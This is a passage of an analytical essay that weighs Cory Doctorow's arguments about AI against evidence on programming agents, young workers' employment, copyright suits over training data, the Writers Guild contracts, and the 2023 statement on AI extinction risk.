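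People who choose AI freely can also end up working harder. Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley spent eight months of 2025 observing a 200-person technology company. Often without being asked, employees took on tasks that others used to do, sent prompts over lunch and in the evening, and kept several AI processes running during meetings. Ye told Counts, who writes for the university, that people were excited at the time but in retrospect felt busier and more stretched. Willison (2026), an experienced programmer who likes these tools, recognized the description and called his productivity boost exhausting.

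By Doctorow's definition, these people are centaurs. Ye warns that employers come to expect the extra output. If a manager starts requiring what an employee first produced out of enthusiasm, that employee becomes a reverse centaur, even though the software hasn't changed.

### Tasks that take a day

By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Engineers at the payments company Stripe merge over 1,300 pull requests a week in which agents wrote every line, according to *Vibe Coding*. Google's chief executive said in 2026 that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code and that engineers approved it.

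Doctorow's premise that AI just guesses words doesn't fit well with this. A language model does produce its output piece by piece, each chosen from a set of probabilities. But suppose a day's programming involves 300 decisions, and a program that only guesses gets each one right 99 percent of the time. It would complete the day's work without an error about 5 percent of the time ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). To do much better, it has to be far more accurate or correct its own mistakes. Agents do correct their mistakes by running the code, reading the error message and trying again, and their makers train them on tasks where the reward depends on whether the program works.

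This also changes the kind of mistake that reaches a reviewer. An invented library name usually fails on the first run, and the agent replaces it. Newman and colleagues heard about a more typical case, in which an AI fixed a bug as asked but damaged the mail view that nearly everybody used. The team noticed only after merging the change. The AI lacked knowledge of the wider product, as a new employee might. So Doctorow is right that subtle errors get through, but his explanation for them is out of date.

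### Proofs instead of readers

A company can rule out some errors without relying on a vigilant reader by having a computer check a mathematical proof that the program never makes them.

In formal verification, someone states exactly what a program must never do, such as read memory that doesn't belong to it. An AI or a human expert then writes a proof that the program never does this. A separate program, the proof checker, checks every step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow, so nobody has to trust the AI. Experts have written such proofs by hand for decades, but it took 20 person-years to verify the core of one operating system, seL4.

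A proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. For example, a proof that a program can't crash with a memory error doesn't show that the program does its job. People can also write down the wrong property. If they require a sorting program's output to be in order but forget to require that it keep all the items, a program that always returns an empty list passes. Someone still has to read the statement of what the software should do, although that is often much shorter than the software. A proof would have caught the mail bug only if someone had thought to write down how mail should look.

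### Hiring and layoffs

The best American data show employment lagging among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. This is nearly the reverse of what we would expect if employers were dismissing expensive senior people and keeping cheaper ones to check the machine, which would reduce employment among older workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records for millions of workers up to June 2026. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment had fallen by about 11 percent since November 2022 in the most exposed occupations and had grown by about 10 percent in the others. The exposed group is therefore 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers have no comparable gap. Most of the young workers' shortfall comes from reduced hiring, with little sign of more dismissals.

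The gap had widened from 15 percent a year earlier, and it remains when the researchers exclude technology companies and computer occupations. But it shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. The researchers describe the gap without claiming that AI caused it.

They also note that the gap is larger in their payroll records than in national surveys, and that research with other data and methods has had varied results. A policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) cites other studies from the United States and Britain whose results agree with those of Brynjolfsson and colleagues.

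Doctorow could reasonably say that a boss who believes an AI salesman may stop hiring rather than fire people. Hiring figures can't show whether the boss was right, but they do suggest that Doctorow is wrong about who is harmed. Senior programmers have mostly kept their jobs and now review more code, while fewer beginners get the chance to become senior. Eventually this would leave nobody who knows how to do the work, which is the shortage Doctorow fears, even if the AI companies never went bankrupt.

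Layoffs at technology companies are weaker evidence that AI is replacing programmers than they may seem. In the Washington speech, Doctorow said that these companies had fired 500,000 workers in three years. That period starts around the launch of ChatGPT, when AI could not yet have replaced many of them. Google announced 12,000 job cuts in January 2023, seven weeks after the launch. According to Gizmodo, Doctorow compares those cuts with Google's $70 billion purchase of its own shares, a comparison that suggests the company wanted to please shareholders. Many technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic, and borrowing became much more expensive in 2022. The technology writer Anil Dash thinks AI has so far served mostly to displace tech workers, but he adds in *What do coders do after AI?* (2026) that it isn't as simple as bosses firing coders because AI can write code.

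The idea that layoffs advertise AI is hard to test, and it makes the layoffs even harder to interpret. If companies that sell AI gain by crediting it for job cuts, they will also credit it for cuts they would have made anyway. Their announcements are then poor evidence, for Doctorow or anyone else, that AI replaced workers.

At a company He and colleagues studied that had bought AI, output per developer roughly doubled while total output grew 3.1 times, so about 50% more people were submitting code. Some were probably managers who had returned to programming. But the company evidently used AI to produce more software, and there is no sign that it did so with fewer programmers.

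### If the software works

That could change if the company no longer wanted more software. Suppose it has 100 programmers and each produces 1.46 times as much as before. It would need only about 68 of them to produce the same amount of software, but all 100 to produce 46 percent more. As with the radiologists, whether AI displaces programmers depends on demand as well as on how good the AI is.

Doctorow warns that a salesman can persuade your boss to replace you with software that can't do your job. This combines two claims, that the software will fail and that you will be out of work. Both can be true for a while, but a company that replaces its programmers with software that fails will fall behind competitors that kept theirs, and will have to hire again. If the software works, the company has no reason to rehire. Better software therefore weakens the charge that AI companies are cheating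 their customers, but worsens the outlook for programmers.

For programming, the evidence now points toward the second danger. In April 2026 the company with the doubling target was spending $856 a month per programmer on its main coding tool. That is a small fraction of the half a salary Doctorow says employers will pay, so the tool can be a bargain without replacing anyone. Miessler's complaint that Doctorow has a "weak understanding of where AI is now" is fair about programming.

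Even the reverse centaur may be temporary. Newman and colleagues quote a rule from the software company StrongDM, which tells its AI agents that humans must not review the code. If that works, programmers will be spared the miserable job of checking the machine, but employers will have no reason to keep them.

Doctorow briefly allows for this in the speech, where he says that it would still be a problem if AI could do your job, because someone would have to decide what happens to the unemployed. He makes a better argument for that case in a May 2025 post on Pluralistic. Employers, he wrote, can use fired workers as a threat against those who remain, who will accept worse conditions for less money rather than join them. The threat works even if the software is good, and a programmer who has watched it finish a day's work has more reason to take the threat seriously.

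## Illustrators and screenwriters: copyright or collective bargaining

Employers could save a lot by replacing programmers, but most illustrators earn too little for that, so Doctorow needs another explanation for why AI companies publicize replacing artists. In the Washington speech, on Pluralistic, he calls AI art "an ad for AI". He says the same of firing programmers, but says AI art isn't part of the business model. He argues that if image generators put every illustrator out of work, the savings would be undetectable beside the cost of training and running them. He jokes that commercial illustrators' total wages come to less than the kombucha bill at one OpenAI cafeteria.

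The official figures support the argument better than the joke. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts illustrators together with painters and sculptors. Its 2023 wage survey found roughly 11,000 people in this group in paid jobs, earning about $70,000 on average, or just under $800 million in all. By comparison, 5,000 people who each drank a $5 bottle of kombucha every working day would spend about $6 million a year. The survey leaves out the self-employed, so the true wage total may be two or three times as high. If it is $2 billion and AI companies collect half, as in the sales pitch Doctorow describes, they would receive less than 1 percent of what Anthropic and OpenAI now take in each year.

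The result changes if we also count the roughly 210,000 graphic designers in the United States, whose wages total about $14 billion a year. Half of that would be a noticeable sum, but still far too little to repay the industry's spending. Image generators are much cheaper to build than the largest language models. Midjourney, which makes one, has grown without venture capital, and its founder said in 2022 that it was already profitable. So AI art can be a decent small business as well as an advertisement.

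### Alarm that repeats the sales pitch

Doctorow thinks artists' own protests help advertise AI. They warn that AI can do their jobs and will take them, a prospect that horrifies them but delights employers who would like to stop paying people. This is criti-hype, because the artists repeat the seller's claim as a warning. In the Jacobin interview *Is There Life After AI?* (October 2026), he said that investors love a technology that lets them substitute money for expertise. An AI-generated picture demonstrates this well, because anyone can see it and most people know they couldn't have drawn it.

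Doctorow also thinks the companies want the outrage. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that some creative jobs perhaps "shouldn't have been there in the first place", and Doctorow says such remarks are meant to disgust people. He has no evidence that the companies planned this, and Murati may just have been tactless. But employers could draw the same conclusion from the protests whether or not anybody planned them.

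However, an illustrator who says "my clients have stopped hiring me" isn't spreading hype. Doctorow agrees that bosses have fired illustrators. The illustrator might be exaggerating only if they added that the AI does the work equally well.

In Doctorow's view, an artist puts a complicated feeling into a work so that something like it will arise in someone else. An image generator has only the few sentences in its prompt to work from, and it spreads them over a million pixels. He compares this to a professor who gives a chatbot three bullet points about a student and gets back a five-paragraph reference letter with nothing about the student beyond those points. He allows that a person can add meaning by writing detailed prompts, choosing among many versions, or retouching the result.

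This is a reasonable account of why AI pictures can feel empty, but a bank that wants a picture for a mortgage leaflet doesn't need it to convey a feeling. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, by Thomas Malone, Frank Pasquale and Andrew Ting, warns that even artists with a distinctive style may find new work nearly impossible to sell once automatic substitutes cost almost nothing. If that is right, the artists' alarm is justified, even though it also helps those selling AI.

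### Scraping, counting and publishing

Many artists want the law to require a license for AI training. Doctorow thinks this would be a mistake, and he starts by dividing training into steps:

1. A company makes temporary copies of web pages, which is called scraping.
2. Its software analyzes the copies, for example by counting words or pixels and recording which ones occur near each other.
3. The company publishes the results as a model, which Doctorow regards as a collection of facts about the works.

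He considers all of this lawful. Search engines scrape too, and he expects that a ban on scraping would prevent anyone from building a new one after Google. It would also have stopped the Austrian who scraped supermarket websites and showed that the big chains were colluding on prices. He defends counting with the example of someone who buys a bootleg CD and can lawfully publish a list of the adverbs in its lyrics, even if buying the CD was illegal.

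The third step is the most doubtful, because models sometimes reproduce long passages of the works they were trained on, not just facts about them. American courts also ask whether the copying was "fair use" rather than judging each step separately. They weigh the purpose of the use, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original, so two companies running identical software could get different rulings.

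Doctorow sounded more cautious in September 2026, when he wrote in Pluralistic's *Unpermissioned research* that it was "far from obvious or settled" that scraping violates copyright. The courts had still not settled the question in November, according to Williams's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on whether training AI on copyrighted books is fair use. William Alsup found that Anthropic's training was fair use but its library of pirated copies was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reports. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors, but PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) notes that the record contained no evidence of market harm, so authors with better evidence might win.

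Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval on July 20, 2026. AP (2026) reports that the company will pay about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and that authors or publishers had claimed 91 percent of them. Doctorow says Anthropic settled because it feared damages of up to $150,000 a book for downloading the files, and that counting their words infringed nobody's rights. Alsup's ruling supports him. The settlement is roughly 2 percent of the $72 billion or so that Anthropic would have owed at the maximum rate.

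The first appeals court to rule on AI training took a less friendly view on September 29, 2026. Ross Intelligence had built a legal search tool to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. Ross's contractors wrote questions for training the tool using Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the points in a judicial opinion. The tool's users never saw the headnotes. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the court still found the use "minimally transformative, at best", because both companies used the headnotes to help people find relevant law. Ross could have written its questions from ten million free court opinions, but using the headnotes was easier.

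The ruling undermines Doctorow's argument about the separate steps, because the court looked beyond them to the finished product. But Ross's tool only retrieved passages, and it competed directly with the work it had copied. The judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, although lawyers expect others to test the reasoning in generative AI cases soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. One of those cases, against OpenAI, is now before a judge in New York.

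### Who would collect the license fees

Doctorow's better argument is that a new right over AI training wouldn't help artists even if Congress created it. Five publishers, four studios and three record labels dominate their markets. Their standard contracts would require artists to sign over the right, and the companies would then license the work to an AI company and keep the money. He compares giving artists more copyright to giving a bullied child more lunch money, which the bullies will take.

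Doctorow's August 2026 Pluralistic post *IP can't save you from AI* gives the example of Spirit Airlines, whose bankruptcy trustees sold the staff's emails and memos to Google for AI training. Employees had written all of the messages, but their contracts gave the airline the copyright, so the trustees didn't need their permission.

Congress has repeatedly extended copyright since 1976, and Doctorow says artists' share of the media industry's income has fallen over that time to its lowest level ever. He gives no figures in the speech. A fall wouldn't show that the extra rights were useless, because the internet changed how people pay for music and writing over the same decades, and artists might have done even worse without those rights.

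The Copyright Alliance (2026) makes the strongest legal reply in a brief supporting the writers and publishers suing OpenAI. The Alliance argues that AI companies already buy licenses for training material, so copying without paying harms an existing market. This could supply the evidence missing in the Meta case. However, the Alliance represents large media companies as well as individual artists, and Doctorow would say that the media companies will keep the fees. *Two more newsrooms are suing OpenAI* supports his view in the case of journalism, where individual writers and freelancers see little of the licensing money.

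The Authors Guild has a better answer to Doctorow. It says that ordinary book contracts don't give publishers the right to license books for AI training, so publishers have to ask authors first. In 2024 HarperCollins asked some authors for permission, offering them $2,500 a book, half of the fee for a three-year license. They could refuse. Doctorow could reply that new authors will find it hard to refuse once every contract includes a clause allowing AI training.

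Congress could forbid authors to sign the right away. Doctorow provides a good precedent when he attacks Mitch Glazier, the head of the record industry's lobby. In 1999, as a congressional staffer, Glazier slipped an amendment into an unrelated bill to stop musicians from taking their recordings back from their labels. Doctorow says that this right could decide whether an older musician was able to pay the rent. It is part of copyright law, and it helps musicians because it overrides their contracts. *Copyright Law Wasn't Built for the AI Era. We Need 'Learnright.'* (Malone and Pasquale, 2026) proposes a separate right over AI training. The lunch-money argument would be much weaker against such a right if artists couldn't sell it, though Doctorow's worries about search engines and researchers would remain.

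### No copyright for machines

Doctorow prefers the US Copyright Office's existing rule of registering only human work, which lets anyone copy and sell a picture made purely by AI. He reasons that studios hate having their products copied even more than they hate paying artists, so they will keep hiring people.

On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge from Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who wanted his machine recognized as an author. Doctorow wrote in *Supreme Court saves artists from AI* (2026) that the court had "cemented" the rule that copyright requires a human author. That overstates the decision, since declining a case sets no precedent. The Decoder's *Supreme Court AI copyright decision sounds sweeping but actually settles very little* points out that Thaler didn't ask how much a person must contribute to get a copyright, which is the question that matters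 to studios.

If a little editing is enough to secure copyright, a studio could generate a script and pay one writer to revise it. Doctorow notes that a film keeps its copyright when an editor uses AI to change the eyelines of 200 extras, which he considers a good use of AI. Denying copyright to AI output protects even fewer illustrators than screenwriters, because clients such as banks don't much care whether someone copies the picture in a mortgage leaflet.

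### What the screenwriters won

His other remedy is sectoral bargaining, in which all the workers in an industry negotiate with all its employers. The Writers Guild of America comes close to this by negotiating one contract with an alliance representing the major studios. Guild members struck for 148 days in 2023, and Michigan Public (2023) reports that 99 percent of those voting approved the resulting deal.

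Under that deal, writers may choose to use AI, but studios can't require it or pay them less because AI was involved. Studios must also disclose when material they give a writer is AI-generated. These terms come very close to Doctorow's definition of a centaur, and he calls the strike an "unqualified victory".

Doctorow adds that studios can't reduce the number of writers, which is an overstatement. The 2023 contract set minimum staff numbers for writers' rooms, as Rutgers SMLR notes, but a studio can still make fewer shows. The WGA's summary of its 2026 contract mentions an industry contraction that has reduced the number of jobs.

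The 2026 contract, which runs until May 2030, keeps the AI protections. Studios must now notify the guild in writing if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system that generates new material. The guild can then ask to discuss the license, including payment, but the studios don't have to agree to pay. Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026) says the studios refused a key union demand, payment for training.

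This is good evidence for Doctorow's prediction that studios will sell training rights without sharing the money. It also casts some doubt on bargaining, since one of the strongest unions in the arts failed to get a share. The guild had other priorities in 2026, though, above all its health fund, which will receive at least $321 million in additional contributions.

### Why illustrators can't do the same

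Doctorow says that the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 outlawed sectoral bargaining for most workers. This slightly overstates the law, which lets employers bargain jointly if they agree to, as the studios do, but doesn't let a union force them to. A union normally has to win support at one employer at a time, and the 1947 act prohibits most strikes meant to pressure a different company. Only about 6 percent of private-sector workers belong to a union, so few employers face one strong enough to make joint bargaining attractive.

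Most illustrators are freelancers, whom the act excludes from the legal right to bargain collectively, and freelancers who agree on a minimum price risk breaking antitrust law. Screenwriters can bargain because they are employees, but that is also why the studio usually owns the copyright in what they write. American playwrights keep their copyrights but can't bargain collectively the way screenwriters do. Under present law, an artist often has to choose between copyright and a union contract. Doctorow would choose the contract, but illustrators would need changes to both labor and antitrust law to have that choice.

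### Does it reduce the investment?

Doctorow wants critics to concentrate on whatever attracts money to AI. He says that deepfake pornography, election disinformation and AI art are harmful, but that eliminating them all would reduce AI companies' expected income by an amount that "rounds to zero". He says rules against ending the world would also have almost no effect on that income. By this standard, criticism is useful if it makes investors less willing to fund AI.

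By his own reasoning, his copyright remedy fails the test for art because art contributes so little to the investment. It might do slightly better for software. Nobody owns the copyright in a program that AI writes by itself, either, but a company that runs its code on its own servers can keep the code secret.

The Writers Guild contract doesn't threaten investors' expectations for AI either. Only 4,738 members voted on the 2026 deal, and no investor is counting on savings from their wages. Industry-wide bargaining by programmers, nurses and office workers could threaten those expectations, because it would put the savings that employers expect from AI at risk. But Doctorow admits that restoring industry-wide bargaining would be even harder than getting other artists into agreements like the guild's, so investors don't need to worry about it yet.

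Copyright, the remedy Doctorow rejects, might do more damage to the bubble than collective bargaining. The $1.5 billion settlement was too small to do so. It equals about eight days of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, and investors put about $81 billion into the company four months after the judge approved it. The maximum damages of $72 billion would have consumed nearly all of that investment. Doctorow says that media companies want 30 percent of the AI companies' investment capital for their own shareholders. If they got it, AI would become a much worse investment. He has good reasons to oppose the copyright remedy, such as protecting search engines and researchers, but they are unrelated to his test.

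The test also leaves out some of the people AI hurts. A ban on deepfake pornography would help its victims even if investors didn't react, and the 2023 contract lets a screenwriter refuse to work with a chatbot regardless of Anthropic's share price.

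## The 2023 statement on extinction: warning or sales pitch?

Doctorow judges criticism of AI by whether it makes investors less willing to pay for the technology, and by that standard he thinks warnings of human extinction are worse than useless. The best-known warning is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published on May 30, 2023. Its signers urged the world to make reducing the risk that AI wipes out humanity a priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

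Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of three leading AI companies, signed the statement. Executives from Microsoft also signed, but nobody from Meta's leadership did, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The same release lists among the signatories the world's two most cited computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the people who wrote the standard AI textbook. More than 350 people had signed when Goudarzi (2023) reported on the statement in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, count over 100 professors of AI among them. The signatories listed on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also include the environmental writer Bill McKibben, the climate scientist Alan Robock and a former UN disarmament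 chief, Angela Kane.

These people had no AI to sell, so a sales motive can't explain why they signed, though they may have had other motives, such as grants or attention. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) reported that the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz complained that the center's funding was opaque. Much of that funding came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who had also invested in Anthropic. But that connection is a poor explanation of why Hinton signed, since he had just left Google to speak freely.

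### "Look a monster!"

Critics responded within hours. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote that "AI bros" were shouting "Look a monster!" to distract people from data theft, energy use and bias. In VICE's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’*, she said the statement made the technology look far more powerful than it was and drew attention away from the harm AI was already doing. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, thought companies like OpenAI were trying to move the conversation away from whether their systems were legal.

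Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, told Fast Company Middle East that she would believe the signers when they quit their jobs and unplugged the data centers. This is a fair challenge to Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, but Hinton had already quit his job, and most of the professors who signed didn't run data centers.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan were more measured in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They accepted that recent progress had perhaps raised the chance of a rogue AI, but denied that this was urgent, because they thought most of the signers expected such a system only after some unpredictable scientific advance. They argued that a person using AI recklessly or maliciously would do the same harm much sooner. Their case against the urgency of rogue AI has weakened since AI agents began finishing a day's programming on their own,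 but their point about human misuse is as strong as before.

Critics have kept making this charge since the statement was published. In the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna list wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by management software. They say corporate research misdirects regulators toward imaginary scenarios. Their book *The AI Con* (2025) argues that "doomers" and "boosters" both make the mistake of imagining AI as a single force with a will of its own. Bender and Hanna compare language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toys that answer any question at random. That comparison holds up poorly now, but wrongful arrests are just as wrong when the software is capable.

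James O'Sullivan (2025), who teaches at University College Cork, makes a more political argument. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, he describes talk of superhuman AI as an "apparatus of power" that lets the people building it pose as humanity's reluctant guardians, which he calls "neither accidental nor benign". Serazio (2026), a communication professor at Boston College, makes a weaker claim that is easier to defend. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, he argues that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, "intentional or not". He was answering an Anthropic researcher who had resigned that September and insisted that the danger was no marketing stunt.

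Doctorow's version, in the Washington speech on Pluralistic, combines some of these ideas. The whole charge contains four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- A product that could end the world sounds as if it could make a fortune. To establish this, we would need to know that investors or customers pay more after a warning than they would have paid without it.
- A ban on ending the world costs the companies nothing. This depends on what the rules would require, and on whether companies fight them.
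- The warnings draw attention away from present harms. Surveys can test this for the public, but we also need to look at laws, budgets and news coverage.
- Companies issue the warnings for these reasons. Only evidence about what executives believed and intended can support that.

### Do warnings attract money?

Two months before the statement, the columnist Brian Merchant explained how this might work in *Afraid of AI?* (Los Angeles Times, 2023). He argued that people want to try a product that its own makers call frightening, and that companies then buy it because they fear their competitors will, whether or not it proves useful. Merchant cites the historian David Noble, who found that this fear motivated much of the factory automation of the 1970s and 1980s.

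Merchant's best example, though, is a warning about jobs. OpenAI had just published a paper with the University of Pennsylvania which estimated that language models could affect at least half the tasks in about 19 percent of jobs. Executives who read that learn what the software might be for, which they wouldn't learn from a warning that AI might kill everyone. It is therefore much easier to believe that warnings of mass unemployment help sell AI than that warnings of extinction do.

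Serazio tries to bridge this gap by joking that an AI able to wipe out civilization can surely handle some of your work emails. But his own research rather undermines his argument. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. In the ads he describes, AI organizes a book club, writes a child's fan letter and helps with a eulogy. If danger sold AI to the public, we would expect to see some of it in paid advertising. Serazio could answer that the doom warnings are aimed at investors rather than at the consumers who see the commercials.

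Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found no evidence that the warnings caused the investment. They think ChatGPT explains both the alarm and the growth in funding for generative AI, which rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks, so the paper isn't neutral. But the dates support its explanation, because Microsoft agreed to put $10 billion into OpenAI in January 2023, months before the statement. Merchant would say that OpenAI had by then spent years presenting itself as responsibly alarmed. A researcher could test the two explanations by giving fund managers the same prospectus with and without a warning from the founder and asking what they would pay.

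It isn't obvious which way the result would go, because a warning also gives investors a reason to expect regulation. Suppose an investor thinks there is a probability $p_0$ that a company will become enormously valuable. After the warning this rises to $p_1$, but the investor now sees a probability $s$ that a government will stop the company from collecting. The warning raises the price only if

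$$p_1(1-s) > p_0.$$

If the prize is $1 trillion and $p_0$ is 10 percent, the company is worth $100 billion. A warning that raises the chance of success to 12 percent but adds a 20 percent chance of a ban reduces the value to $96 billion. Doctorow's account assumes that $s$ is close to zero. He may be right about what investors think, since governments have done little so far.

The danger did attract one group of backers. Elon Musk, who had long warned about AI, gave OpenAI a large part of its early money. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had spent years urging people to take the risk seriously, led Anthropic's first funding round of $124 million in 2021. They hoped that careful people would build the technology before careless ones did. This supports the claim that warnings bring in money, although these backers were motivated by fear rather than the greed Doctorow supposes. That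 round was tiny compared with what Anthropic later raised from the public, but a start-up depends most on its early investors.

Most people who believe the warning presumably don't respond by buying shares. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended an event at Harvard about a book on AI extinction. After the event, their median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development was 70 percent, and 96 percent wanted reducing that risk to be a priority. People who attend such an event aren't typical, but their response is at least not one that would help sell AI.

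### What a ban would cost

The paperclips in Doctorow's speech come from a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a machine told to make paperclips turns everything into them, including people. Doctorow says that no AI company's revenue projections include a line for "turning the human race into paperclips", so banning it wouldn't cost the industry any investment.

The first half of this is true, but the second doesn't follow. Boeing didn't expect to profit from crashes either. After two of its 737 MAX jets crashed, regulators grounded the model for 20 months in the United States, and the company lost about $20 billion. Safety rules cost money because they restrict the profitable activity that might lead to a disaster. For an AI company, that could mean testing a model for months before selling it, or not training it at all.

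In March 2023, more than 1,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The Los Angeles Times noted that executives from the major AI companies did not support it. Two months later, they signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, which committed them to nothing. This contrast is Doctorow's best evidence here, and a fair reason to think the statement was empty talk from the companies.

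A pause would be expensive. Anthropic's spending commitments, mostly for computing, come to roughly $22 billion every six months if spread evenly. Some of the computers would still serve customers during a pause, and the company would save on other training costs. But its share price depends on rapid growth, and investors would question how it could keep growing with older models.

By Doctorow's own account of growth stocks, a pause could burst the bubble if it convinced investors that AI companies had stopped growing. That is what he wants critics to do, and a pause would do it far more directly than a union contract for screenwriters. Some of the AI safety advocates he dismisses are asking for a pause, the policy that would hurt AI bosses most.

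The companies have also resisted much milder rules. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic dangers and be able to shut them down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, which suggests they expected it to burden them. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Swoboda and colleagues report that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill partly because he feared it would burden the state's AI companies. Bengio says in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that the technology lobby has blocked or watered down such laws in many countries.

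Some critics suspect that the industry's leaders want to shape regulation in their own favor. Lazar and colleagues argue that the rules these leaders propose would cement their power, and Kantrowitz compared them to Facebook, which asked for regulation and then got a say when lawmakers wrote it. This differs from Doctorow's claim, because such rules would cost the large companies money and help them only by costing smaller rivals more. Altman's behavior in May 2023 fits the suspicion quite well. He told the Senate that the government should license the most powerful models, and the following week he said OpenAI might leave the European Union over its AI Act, a threat he withdrew within days. The act would have made the company publish summaries of the copyrighted material it trained on, so he had welcomed a rule about future systems but objected to one about what OpenAI was already doing.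 The California bill fits less well, because OpenAI opposed it even though it concerned future catastrophes and applied only to the largest models.

### What readers worry about after headlines about extinction

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. The first involved 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

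Participants read either five headlines with short introductions or no headlines at all. One group read only about AI as a threat to humanity, another only about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third only about benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings, compared with no headlines.

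| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential risks (scale of 1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The extinction headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, the figures for those harms would be negative, but only one is, a drop of 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That drop falls just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses, and it did not recur in the larger third study. The correction is necessary because the researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5 percent threshold three or four of those would appear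 true by chance. Only the two figures in the table's top row and the +0.18 below them clearly survive the correction.

Participants in every group thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. This fits a later study by people who want the public to take AI risk more seriously. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that talk of extinction had failed to mobilize the public, while unemployment, damaged relationships and mental health raised concern. If that is right, extinction holds people's attention less well than these other harms do.

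The experiments don't settle the matter, because a participant can rate every danger 9 out of 10, while a Senate committee with time for only one hearing has to choose a subject. Participants also answered right after reading five headlines, but the critics are worried about years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people misjudge AI, accepts that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals, but adds that it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

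President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud and job losses, which Swoboda and colleagues take as a sign that existential risk hadn't distracted policymakers from those problems. O'Sullivan replies that the order's most forceful obligations applied to large future models. Both descriptions are accurate. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes around the time he vetoed the one on catastrophes, which is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if the distraction argument were right.

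In August 2023, three months after the statement, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $1.33 million over three years. The foundation's 2021 grant had been $570,000 over five years, so the yearly amount nearly quadrupled. The league clearly wasn't short of funding, though ChatGPT was making everyone more interested in AI, and the league might have received even more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

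Safety advocates reply that the two kinds of concern support each other. When the Center for AI Safety released the statement, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said that governments had to deal with misinformation and misuse as well. Bengio writes that people have asked him to stop talking about catastrophe because it would "suck all the air out of the room". He points out that nobody asks climate campaigners to keep quiet for the sake of child laborers. He argues that both camps want governments to regulate AI, and that their quarrel mostly helps the companies that don't want regulation. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a response to the Zurich experiments, concedes that attention is sometimes limited, especially in politics. It also says that when people raise several dangers at once, opponents can attack the weakest and ignore the others, and that critics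 of existential risk do this a lot.

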